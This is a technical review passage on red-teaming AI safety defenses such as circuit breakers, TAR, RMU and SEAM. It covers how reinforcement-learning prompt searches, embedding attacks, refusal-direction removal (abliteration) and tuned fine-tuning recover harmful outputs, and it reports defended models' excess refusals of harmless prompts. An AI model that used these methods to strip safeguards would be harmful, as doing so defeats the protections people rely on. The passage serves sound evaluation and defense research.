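Most of the attacks in Zou and colleagues' suite predate RR and so, unlike adaptive attacks, do not exploit the way it works. Days after the release of the RR models, Thompson and Sklar (2024) pointed out in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* that attacks in the suite pushed the model to begin its response by agreeing to help. They found the defended model moderately vulnerable when they aimed at other openings. An attack that used the model's activations to guide the search for a prompt broke it easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent text.

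In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, including circuit breakers, with attacks chosen and tuned for each. They attacked circuit breakers with reinforcement learning. A language model without safety training wrote a prompt, received a score based on the defended model's response, and tried again, with five rounds per session and 32 sessions per request. Training then made the attacking model more likely to write prompts like those that had scored well. The score combined the output of HarmBench's classifier with a measure of how likely the defended model was to produce the harmful text. The attack reached an ASR of 100 percent on HarmBench.

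An attacker that trains against an automatic judge may learn to fool the judge. In a test of another defense, Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence that the defense had failed, so they checked all their attacks by hand. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, however much computing that took. Their 100 percent success rate is therefore a poor estimate of what a casual user would achieve, but it does refute the claim that no prompt brings the behavior out.

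Nasr and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They group circuit breakers with defenses that train on known attacks and fail to generalize to new ones, but RR's training set contains harmful requests and answers, not a collection of jailbreak prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest instead that some prompts lead to harmful answers through internal states unlike those the training set produces. Nasr and colleagues did not examine internal states, so their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

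### Asking for unlearned knowledge

For unlearning, a prompt test measures whether a different prompt brings back the right answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biosecurity questions by adding worked examples, translating or rephrasing the questions, replacing technical terms, and putting irrelevant text in front. The accuracy of models with RR or RMU barely changed, and these models kept their general ability. Models with TAR also resisted the prompts, but they did worse on general questions, so some of their apparent resistance may be a loss of ability. With Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), one simple change of prompt raised accuracy to 57.3 percent, not far below the original model's 66.5 percent.

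Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU and TAR remove knowledge robustly, but their test cannot establish that. Only 40 percent of the RMU model's answers were one of the four permitted letters, and about 40 percent of those were correct, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Li, Han and colleagues had already obtained more from an RMU model by using human red-teamers. They made 43 of the biosecurity questions open-ended and gave the red-teamers 240 hours in all. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, but their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks together. The two studies used different models and question formats, but prompts can clearly recover more than the fixed rewordings did.

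### Refusals of harmless prompts

A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing too much, so testers also send harmless ones. Zou and colleagues used 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. RR raised the refusal rate on these requests from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama-3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral. For the RR models, the refusal count included improbable text as well as refusal phrases, since gibberish is as useless as a refusal. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6 percent of the same requests.

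Thompson and Sklar found a far larger side effect. The refusal rate on or-bench-80k, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose from 4 to 38.5 percent.

Both results can be right. Most of what people ask a chatbot is unrelated to dangerous subjects, so a defense that reacts to those subjects will rarely interfere. Suppose RR caused extra refusals only on prompts like those in or-bench-80k, at the rate Thompson and Sklar measured. If 12 percent of the prompts in a sample were of that kind, refusals would rise by about four percentage points, which is what Zou and colleagues observed. The WildChat figure is the better guide for a general assistant, while the or-bench-80k figure is more relevant to someone planning to use the model in a hospital or a computer security firm.

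The red-teamers' comments support the same conclusion. One reported that the answer to a general question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease. Others wrote that a single such failure spoiled the rest of the conversation and that the model seemed to react to particular terms.

Harmless prompts close to the forbidden subject also provide evidence about removal. If training had removed only the ability to help with harm, the model should still answer harmless questions that use the same vocabulary. A sharp rise in refusals on those questions suggests that the model has learned to react to the subject itself. The RR model showed this rise even though its retain set included XSTest, a collection similar to or-bench-80k.

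### What a failed search establishes

Let X be the set of all messages and conversations that a user could send, and let s(x) be the probability that the model answers x harmfully. The claim that no prompt works is a claim about the largest value of s(x) anywhere in X. A tester can try only some subset S, and

max s(x) over S ≤ max s(x) over X.

One successful prompt refutes the claim that training removed a behavior, but a failed attack leaves the claim open, because a prompt outside the set tried may work. Adding attacks to the set can raise the highest success rate found but never lower it. Success rates against representation rerouting (RR) rose as the search improved, though the defense stayed the same. The best text attack on Llama-3 succeeded on 7.5 percent of requests in Zou and colleagues' test, the red-teamers succeeded on 51.7 percent, and the reinforcement-learning attack on circuit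 breakers reached 100 percent.

Testing more requests doesn't close this gap. Zou and colleagues tried GCG on Cygnet, and it failed on all 240 requests. If the requests are independent samples, that result rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a GCG success rate above about 1.2 percent on requests of this kind. But this limit doesn't apply to people using a chat window, who succeeded on 70.4 percent.

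Even a strong adaptive search can miss many attacks that people find. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with a public competition on 29 scenarios in which attackers plant instructions in data that an AI agent reads. The search succeeded in 69 percent of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each, while at least one competitor succeeded in every scenario.

A failed search for jailbreaks is more informative when the tester states how much effort went into it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse. Where the testers find none, as with the most recent Claude and GPT models, they put a "greater than" sign in front of the cost. An attacker who followed their method would probably have to spend at least that much, and perhaps far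 more, but one with a better method might spend less. On the two models where the testers did find universal jailbreaks, expert-guided searches found roughly ten times as many as random search, so a "greater than" figure from random search alone could be well above what an expert would need to spend.

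## Testing with embeddings and activations

A prompt search can fail simply because text is hard to search. Each position in a Llama-3 prompt must hold one of 128,256 token embeddings, whereas an embedding-space test allows any vector.

This makes the search much easier. Text changes only in jumps from one token to another, so GCG has to use the model's gradients to suggest replacements and then try them out. A vector can change by any small amount, so the tester can follow the gradient directly, much as training does with the weights. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, write the goal as finding the vectors e that minimize

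L(F(x ‖ e), y),

where x stands for the embeddings of the harmful request, x ‖ e is the request with the extra vectors attached, F is the model with its weights frozen, and L is the cross-entropy of the target y. The target is only an opening sentence that agrees to help, so it contains none of the harmful answer. The attack took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, while GCG took more than 1,300.

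Normally, only someone who holds the weights can run such a test, because a hosted service accepts text and converts it into embeddings on the provider's machines. For this reason, Zou and colleagues called the attack "unrealistically strong" for language models. Success with optimized vectors also doesn't show that any text would succeed. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each optimized vector with the embedding of the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. However, when they asked a Llama-2 model under embedding attack to write 200 jailbreak prompts for each request, these prompts succeeded on 43.6 percent of the requests.

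A failed embedding attack could in principle be more informative than a failed prompt attack. Every prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so for inputs of a given length,

max s over prompts ≤ max s over all vectors,

where s is again the probability of a harmful answer. If the best possible vectors could not draw out a harmful answer, no prompt could. The difficulty is that a tester never knows whether the search found the best vectors, and the first embedding tests of circuit breakers did not come close.

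### The attack on circuit breakers, strengthened

In Zou and colleagues' tests, the embedding attack rarely succeeded against models with representation rerouting (RR). Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious because in other areas of machine learning, attacks that can change continuous inputs without limit are expected to succeed every time. They therefore kept the original code and the HarmBench judge but changed the attack in three ways, without tuning its settings.

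| Version of the embedding attack | ASR on Llama-3 with RR | ASR on Mistral with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| New optimizer and starting point | 51.7 | 57.2 |
| The same, counting any success among 20 outputs | 100 | 100 |

They first replaced the optimizer, because the original was very sensitive to its learning rate. They also changed the starting point of the search. The original attack started from the embeddings of a row of x's, and the models often produced the agreeable opening sentence and then kept writing x's. These runs reached the attack's target but still counted as successes for the defense. Starting from the embeddings of a meaningful instruction solved this problem.

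The last change was to judge 20 outputs per request instead of one. Schwinn and Geisler generated an output after every five steps of the optimization and counted the request as a success if the judge classified any of them as harmful. This helps the attacker because the optimization targets only the opening sentence, and the vectors that produce that sentence most reliably may not lead to the most harmful continuation.

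On Llama-3, better optimization added 42.1 percentage points to the attack's success rate, and using 20 outputs added 48.3. On Mistral, the gains were 41.5 and 42.8. The two kinds of change contributed about equally, but the split depends on the order in which the researchers made them. Using 20 outputs with the original, weaker attack might have raised its success rate a great deal or hardly at all.

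The jump to 100 percent could therefore occur even if the defense still stopped most harmful outputs. If each output independently had a 25 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful for 99.7 percent of requests. Whether this way of counting is fair depends on the threat model. An attacker with the weights can quickly generate and read 20 outputs, and Schwinn and colleagues argue that a model should not disclose sensitive information even over repeated attempts. For a claim of removal, the stricter count is the right one, because a single harmful output shows that the model can still produce harmful content.

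Counting any success among 20 outputs also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless outputs, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless outputs about 64 percent of the time. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 outputs by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, though other outputs for the same request were harmful. Among 20 outputs that the judge had called harmless, they found three harmful ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judge missed harmful outputs more often than it wrongly flagged harmless ones.

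Later work gives more reason for caution. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100 percent, but an informal review by hand gave only about 42 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose corresponding author is Schwinn, compared four automatic judges, including HarmBench's, with 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and attacks that generate many outputs benefited most from their errors. This result overstates how badly the judges do on ordinary replies, because the sample contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. None of the outputs came from embedding attacks, but the study's advice to look for several harmful outputs per request instead of one would have made Nguyen and colleagues' 100 percent easier to interpret.

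### When every model fails

Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded on 100 percent of requests against Llama-2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues later got the same result on a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters. One could fairly object that an attack that succeeds against every model can't be used to judge circuit breakers in particular.

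The objection is right about comparisons. If the defended and undefended models both score 100, the test cannot rank them, and it doesn't suggest that RR removed less than some other method. Nor does it show that RR was useless against embedding attacks, since the original, weaker version of the attack did much worse against the defended models. *Soft Prompt Threats* allowed the attack up to 2,000 steps against the circuit-breaker models and 200 against the others, which suggests that the researchers expected more resistance. But the average time hardly differed, at 1.3 and 1.4 seconds for the two defended models and 1.1 to 1.2 for the rest.

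Despite this objection, the claim of special robustness still fails, because it rested on the embedding attack failing. The claim that training removed the ability to produce harmful outputs also fails, because the attack leaves the weights unchanged and the models still produced harmful outputs for every request. Ordinary models do the same, which shows only that the ability is common. For all of these results, Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so the outputs show that the models will write harmful-looking text, but not how useful it would be.

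Schwinn and colleagues also showed that a single attack can work across many requests, so an attacker would not need a new search for each one. They optimized one set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and attached it to the other half. The attack succeeded on 96.3 percent of the unseen requests for Llama-3 with RR and 97.5 percent for Mistral with RR, compared with 91.6 percent for Llama-2.

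Schwinn and Geisler describe their embedding attack as a "sanity check". They consider it too strong to represent a realistic attacker on a proprietary model, and mostly relevant to models with open weights. Its main use is to expose weak testing. If a defense seems to withstand an attacker with unlimited control of the input vectors, it is more likely that the attack was badly tuned than that the defense is nearly unbreakable, so the tester should improve the attack before believing the result.

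A weaker version of the test can rank defenses. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) varied how many of the numbers in each vector the attacker could change, from one in 32 to all of them. They tested their own method, AdLIRA, which trains a model to represent a harmful request as if it were a harmless one, while other layers search for harmful states that still get through. AdLIRA blocked more attacks when the attacker controlled every number than rival defenses, including circuit breakers, did when the attacker controlled one in 32. If this result holds up, it would be an exception to the rule that unlimited attacks always succeed. But Easley and Farquhar ran the attack themselves, and circuit breakers once had similarly good results. An outside team tuning the attack against AdLIRA would provide better evidence.

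Tests of unlearning can use the model before unlearning as a baseline. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about the Harry Potter books to test a Llama-2 model trained to forget the books. The original model answered 34.5 percent correctly and the unlearned model 3.6 percent. An embedding attack that contained no hint of the answers raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9 percent, so it apparently retained most of the knowledge the original model had shown.

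Here too, part of the gain came from how answers were counted. For the 30.9 percent score, a question counted as correct if any of 20 attempts was correct, while the original model had one attempt per question. Drawing 100 random answers from the unlearned model without changing its embeddings reached 27.8 percent. Combining random answers with the attack reached 38.2 percent, more than the original model's score, which suggests that the two scores measure different things. The result is still strong evidence against removal, since the unlearned model did produce the answers, but it does not show that the attack restored almost all of the original model's ability.

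### Removing the refusal direction

A tester with the weights can also change the activations between layers. Zou and colleagues tried this on RR. They used the differences between the model's states on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to calculate a direction at each layer associated with refusing or complying, and then pushed the states along it while the model wrote. The attack succeeded on only 8.7 percent of requests against Llama-3 with RR. A plausible reason is that RR is meant to act on harmful states after a refusal has failed, so disabling the refusal should not disable RR. The researchers also used one fixed strength for each model, and the embedding attack showed how much a fixed setting can understate what an attack can do.

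TAR and SEAM are more exposed to this kind of test. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) trains a SEAM model so that the weight changes that improve it at harmful tasks point in the opposite direction from those that improve it at ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning it on harmful data therefore also damages its general ability.

Wang and colleagues tested the trap by fine-tuning a defended Llama-2 model on categories of harm that its training had left out. The trap worked against the most aggressive attack: the model's average on four general benchmarks fell from 50.9 to 26.6, and its harmfulness score was zero. The gentlest attack raised the harmfulness score to 11.7, compared with 27.1 for the plain model, and left the benchmark average almost unchanged at 49.7. That attack narrowly succeeded by the standard they used in another experiment, which counted a model as compromised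 if its harmfulness exceeded 10 percent while its benchmark average stayed above 30. They assumed an attacker who holds the weights, but they tried only fine-tuning attacks.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defenses with two interventions that need no training. One is prefilling, with the same short, agreeable opening for every request. The other is removal of the refusal direction, which practitioners call abliteration. It builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and co-authors that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations. The tester estimates this direction by averaging the model's states on harmful prompts and on harmless ones and taking the difference. Let r be that direction, scaled to length 1, and h any internal state. The intervention replaces h with

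h − α(h · r)r.

Setting α to 1 removes the state's component along r, including whatever the model encoded there, and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Kuo and colleagues made the change permanent by editing the weights, which counts as tampering in Tamirisa and colleagues' terminology even though the attacker never runs a training step.

They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the ASR, in percent, on three sets of harmful requests with HarmBench's judge.

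| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

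SEAM made the model refuse more but offered almost no protection once the refusal direction was removed. This is because its training objective creates a trap that depends on the direction of the updates in harmful fine-tuning, and removing the refusal direction involves no such updates. The model's MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0 to 61.5 percent, so it did not self-destruct.

Prefilling the response with a short generic opening had little effect on any of the models. This is weak evidence of resistance, because such an opening is probably close to the least that an attacker would try. Zou and colleagues' prefills, which restated the request, succeeded 84.9 percent of the time on plain Llama-3, though the two tests used different models.

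To score removal of the direction, Kuo and colleagues tried the edit at each of 32 layers with three strengths and counted a request as a success if any of the 96 versions produced a harmful answer. This has the same weakness as counting any of 20 outputs, and the scores without an attack had no comparable number of chances. They therefore also tested fewer versions. One version, chosen on separate requests, succeeded against SEAM on 58 percent of BeaverTails and 84 percent of AdvBench requests, but on only 8 percent of HarmBench requests. With five versions, the HarmBench success rate was 90 percent. Repeated chances therefore cannot explain SEAM's failure.

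### How well TAR resisted

TAR's results are much harder to interpret because the paper reports different figures for what it describes as the same experiment. Removing the direction succeeds against TAR on 33 percent of HarmBench requests in the main results, but on 77 percent with the full search in the comparison of budgets. The two figures for AdvBench are 62 and 68 percent, while those for BeaverTails and all of SEAM's agree. The 33 percent figure also conflicts with the 52 percent reported for a search of only five randomly chosen versions of the edit, because a search of all 96 versions cannot do worse than a search of five of them.

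The choice between 33 and 77 percent matters because TAR complied with 29 percent of the HarmBench requests before any attack, four times the rate of the undefended model. The intervention added four percentage points if 33 percent is right and 48 if 77 percent is right. In the first case, most of the harmful answers reflect TAR's poor refusals. The paper's summary, that the safeguarded models start below 10 percent, doesn't hold for TAR on these requests. In a later experiment on BeaverTails, with a different judge and different requests, TAR's rate after removal of the direction was 83 percent instead of 26.

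Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models instead of using the ones Tamirisa and colleagues released. They used 4 to 16 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 64 in the original work, where longer simulations gave better protection. Their version scored 47.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 68.0 for the undefended model, so some of its apparent resistance may be a general loss of the ability to write competent answers. The safest reading is that TAR resisted this test better than SEAM, but by an uncertain margin and with a large drop in MMLU score.

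Kuo and colleagues conclude that the defenses improve refusal but leave in place harmful knowledge from the model's original training. This is a reasonable inference for SEAM, because the tester found the direction using harmful prompts but no harmful answers, and deleting one direction is unlikely to add detailed new content. The inference is weaker for TAR because the figures conflict. The judge also scored compliance, not accuracy, so the experiment shows that the models could still write harmful answers but not how much they knew. The version of TAR that Kuo and colleagues tested trains a model to keep preferring refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues make the stronger claim for a separate version, designed for hazardous knowledge, which this experiment did not test.

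### Training against the removal of refusal

Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which works much like TAR but simulates a different attacker. During training, the developer removes the refusal direction at the layer where doing so makes harmful answers most likely and measures how readily the edited model produces them. To make those answers less likely, the developer then applies the gradient computed at the attacked weights directly to the original weights, as TAR does.

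On Google's small Gemma-3-1B model, ART lowered the success rate of direction removal on BeaverTails from 93 to 49 percent for the undefended model, from 80 to 64 percent for SEAM and from 76 to 55 percent for TAR. The undefended model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 11 percent, although TAR's fell. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99 to 65 percent but left that of fine-tuning at about 77 percent. Adding ART to TAR was the best combination in the experiment, with rates of 67 percent for direction removal and 43 percent for fine-tuning, though both are still high.

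*INSEP* (2026), which presents another defense, points out that the robustness gained from this kind of training depends on the particular estimate of the refusal direction used in training, and an attacker can estimate the direction in other ways. According to the paper, earlier defenses of this type had each been tested against at most one attack from the family. INSEP instead makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along the estimated direction, so that removing the direction should no longer remove the refusal.

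Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, also tries to hide the refusal direction, by replacing the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusting later layers to compensate. Even if this worked completely, it would protect only the refusal, and whatever the refusal holds back would remain in the model. The gains so far are uneven. The defense raised Llama-3-8B's refusal score after direction removal by 2.16 points, with less than half a percentage point lost on MMLU. It raised Gemma-2-9B's score by 14.70 points, with a larger loss of ability, but the rate of harmful outputs stayed about the same as the undefended model's.

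## Testing by fine-tuning the weights

Fine-tuning tests are directly relevant to the claim that no low-effort change to the model brings the behavior back. Unlike RR, TAR trains a model to pass these tests.

### Choices that can flip the verdict

At step t, fine-tuning changes the weights θ according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient of the attacker's loss on a small batch of examples and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. (Common optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the gradient.) The tester chooses the data, the number of steps, the learning rate at each step and which weights may change.

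Fine-tuning on harmless text can restore a harmful capability, depending on the text and the training settings. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts to check that ordinary users could still adapt it. Its accuracy rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent on economics questions but only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent on biosecurity questions, which suggests that the safeguard survived this fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned a TAR model on text that TAR's own training had treated as harmless, at a learning rate ten times as high, and most of the biosecurity accuracy came back.

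The number of fine-tuning steps matters because some defenses only delay the attacker, so they pass a short test but fail a long one. A very long test, however, may teach the model the behavior from scratch. *TamperTest*, a 2026 testing framework, measures safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning run and combines the measurements into one score, so the result should depend less on when the tester stops.

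If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes and the defense seems to hold, while too high a rate wrecks the model. A wrecked model scores about 25 percent on WMDP, the same as a perfectly defended one. Checking the model's general ability would normally tell the two apart, but TAR aims to make harmful fine-tuning go badly, so a collapse may mean either that the defense worked or that the attack was poorly tuned.

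The tester can update every weight or train only small LoRA adapters. LoRA was among the more successful attacks on TAR, even though it trains far fewer parameters. This may be because TAR's training simulated only attackers that updated all the weights.

A tester who tries many fine-tuning configurations can report the average result or the worst one. The worst is the better guide to security, because an attacker needs only one configuration that works and can keep the resulting model for good. The average gives a rough idea of how much searching the attacker would have to do.

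### TAR and its rivals

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning configurations of 500 steps each, running each one three times with different random seeds. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions and, as a measure of general ability, on the MMLU subjects unrelated to biosecurity.

| Defense | MMLU before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
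|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| SOPHON-AR | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

LLMU is an earlier unlearning method, Random Mapping is TAR's first phase, and SOPHON-AR is an adaptation of a defense for image models. The first three defenses in the table looked about as good as TAR before the attacks, but afterward accuracy was back above 60 percent for all three. Fine-tuning undid about 86 percent of RMU's reduction in accuracy but only 17 percent of TAR's. The comparison with Random Mapping alone shows that TAR's second phase accounts for almost all of the difference.

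SOPHON-AR has the lowest accuracy after the attacks, but it also scores barely above chance on general questions before any attack. It resists fine-tuning largely because it has little ability left. TAR's general ability fell much less, by 12.6 percentage points, and by an average of 10.6 points across the biosecurity, chemical and cybersecurity versions.

In the other two subjects, the average scores after the attacks were close to chance, at 27.1 percent for chemical security and 28.6 percent for cybersecurity. But the undefended model scored only 47.8 and 46.4 percent, so these results are less impressive than they look.

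The average for biosecurity, 35.2 percent, also obscures whether every attack recovered a little of the lost accuracy or a few recovered nearly all of it. Twenty of the 26 configurations used the same hazardous text with different settings, and only two used LoRA. An attack that restored all of the lost accuracy would raise the average by just 1.6 points.

The refusal experiment was smaller. Tamirisa and colleagues used five configurations, all trained on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Ten passes through this set take about 170 steps with 32 examples per step, or 340 with 16. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on a fixed set of HarmBench attack prompts before and after fine-tuning.

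| Model | MT-Bench before attack | ASR before | ASR after (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with refusal training only | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3 with RR | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3 with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-2 with RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8 | 74.5 |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 6.0 | 25.0 | 78.3 |

RepNoise, a defense that trains a model to turn its internal states on harmful text into random noise, and R2D2 started from other models, so only the first three rows are directly comparable. (The paper's running text gives TAR's rate after the attack as 61.7 percent, but its tables give 63.9.)

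RR was by far the best defense against prompts before fine-tuning and the worst afterward. Five similar attacks are too few to establish that RR makes a model easier to corrupt than plain refusal training does, but they provide no evidence that it helps. Someone who chose a defense by its results on prompts would have chosen RR, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would have made the model comply with most of the attack prompts.

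TAR did better, but its advantage over the undefended model was only 8.6 points, and TAR started with twice that model's attack success rate. Qi and colleagues tested only the version of TAR meant to restrict hazardous knowledge, because the claimed benefit for refusal was marginal.

### Rerunning the attacks on TAR

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, after tests with 28 attack configurations. Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested that claim and a similar one for RepNoise, using the developers' released models and only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their defenses covered.

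Qi and colleagues first changed only the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning normally shuffles the training data, so two runs with the same settings can end differently. RepNoise's original test code had turned shuffling off, so repeated runs gave identical results. They turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

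For TAR, they reran three of the original attacks, with 1,000 steps and five random seeds each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought biosecurity accuracy back to about 45 percent. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the original results weren't wrong. But for each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60 percent, not far from the original Llama model's 70 percent, so an attacker would only have needed to repeat an existing attack a few times.

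When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used public library, the attacks on both defenses became more consistent.

They then investigated why TAR sometimes resisted attack. In the first few steps of an attack, the gradients on the TAR model were extremely large and the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspect that these early updates damaged the model so much that the rest of the run could not recover the knowledge. Smaller steps at the start would then avoid the damage, so they tested a schedule that raised the learning rate more gradually and lowered it again later. The spike in the loss disappeared, and the attack recovered the accuracy much more reliably.

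This is more informative than another successful attack because it suggests that TAR's training made the first steps of fine-tuning risky for the attacker but didn't make the knowledge hard to recover afterward. That explanation also fits TAR's objective, which doesn't directly reward the model for lacking the knowledge.

Qi and colleagues also found that how the questions were asked could change the verdict even before any fine-tuning. TAR's first released model scored about 25 percent on the usual WMDP test, which uses only the probabilities of the answer letters. The model scored above 45 percent when they put the same questions in Llama's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. This weakness disappeared when TAR's developers cleaned their training data for the second release.

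Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance varies at 1,000 steps and traced the discrepancy to a software fault. The library that shuffled their data had used a default random seed instead of the ones they set. As a result, the test attacks presented the data in orders that TAR had already encountered in the simulated attacks during training.

With the fault corrected, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps under different orderings and became unpredictable after that. The revised paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and the 35.2 percent average comes from the corrected tests.

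The reply answers the objection about random seeds but only partly answers the rest. The revised test suite includes attacks with a short, gentle start, but not the more gradual schedule that Qi and colleagues found most reliable. That attack ran for 1,000 steps, so its success may be compatible with TAR holding for 500. The results of both papers therefore support the claim that TAR slows many fine-tuning attacks for a few hundred steps, but not the original claim of 5,000 steps or any claim that the knowledge is gone.

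### Damage that one benchmark missed

Tamirisa and colleagues used accuracy on MMLU to measure how much general ability their biosecurity version lost. Qi and colleagues repeated the measurement on TAR's second release and added six more tests of general ability. All the scores except those for MT-Bench are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | Llama-3 | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7 | 55.0 |
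| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation over several turns | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 44.2 | 31.6 |

The measured loss was smallest on MMLU, at about 16 percent of the original score. On a multiple-choice test scored by letter probabilities, the model only has to rank four options, while solving a mathematics problem requires it to write several coherent sentences. The TAR model wrote nonsense on many of the tasks that required writing.

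The damage was worst on topics close to the forbidden subject. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is, and the TAR model often answered them with gibberish. They measured the answers' perplexity, or how improbable the answers were under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model's answers and 16.4 for TAR's. A method that removed only hazardous knowledge should not have degraded these answers.

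TAR's training also weakened the model's ordinary refusals. The share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers rose from 22.2 to 32.2 percent in one set of requests and from 4.3 to 18.8 percent in another. This version of TAR did not target either set, but a developer who used it to make a model safer would have made it less safe in other respects.

### Forty trials for every attack

Hossain and colleagues designed the TamperBench benchmark to make it harder for a defense to look strong because an attack was badly tuned. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune on harmless data and three on harmful data, one of them in several languages. Three use jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with prompts that use a particular style of jailbreak. The ninth is an embedding attack.

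An automated search tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, for a total of 360 trials per model. The benchmark scores the answers with StrongREJECT, from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. For each attack, it reports the highest score among the configurations that stayed within the 10 percent cap on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy.

Under these rules, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 for every model. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. Five models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defenses that other groups had built and released.

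| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | What the defense does in training | Highest harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.88 |
| RR | Disrupts harmful internal states | Above 0.74 |
| CRL | Extends circuit breaking by contrasting harmful and harmless states | 0.87 |
| ReFAT | Simulates removal of the refusal direction | Above 0.74 |
| LAT | Simulates attacks on internal states | Above 0.74 |
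| TAR | Simulates fine-tuning attacks | About 0.76 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that these five defenses generally fail to reduce harmfulness after tampering. CRL showed a small benefit when the fine-tuning data were harmless, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest gain they describe.

That gain is hard to interpret because TAR's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 18 percent before any tampering, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers that didn't include the requested letter, but accuracy rose only to 24 percent when a language model graded the answers by their content. Since StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers, a less capable model may score lower without being more likely to refuse.

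It is also unclear which version of TAR Hossain and colleagues attacked. They compare the model's loss of ability with the MMLU figures for TAR's biosecurity version. If they attacked that version, a test of general refusal would be a poor measure of whether its training had worked, because its developers had trained it to withhold knowledge about biology.

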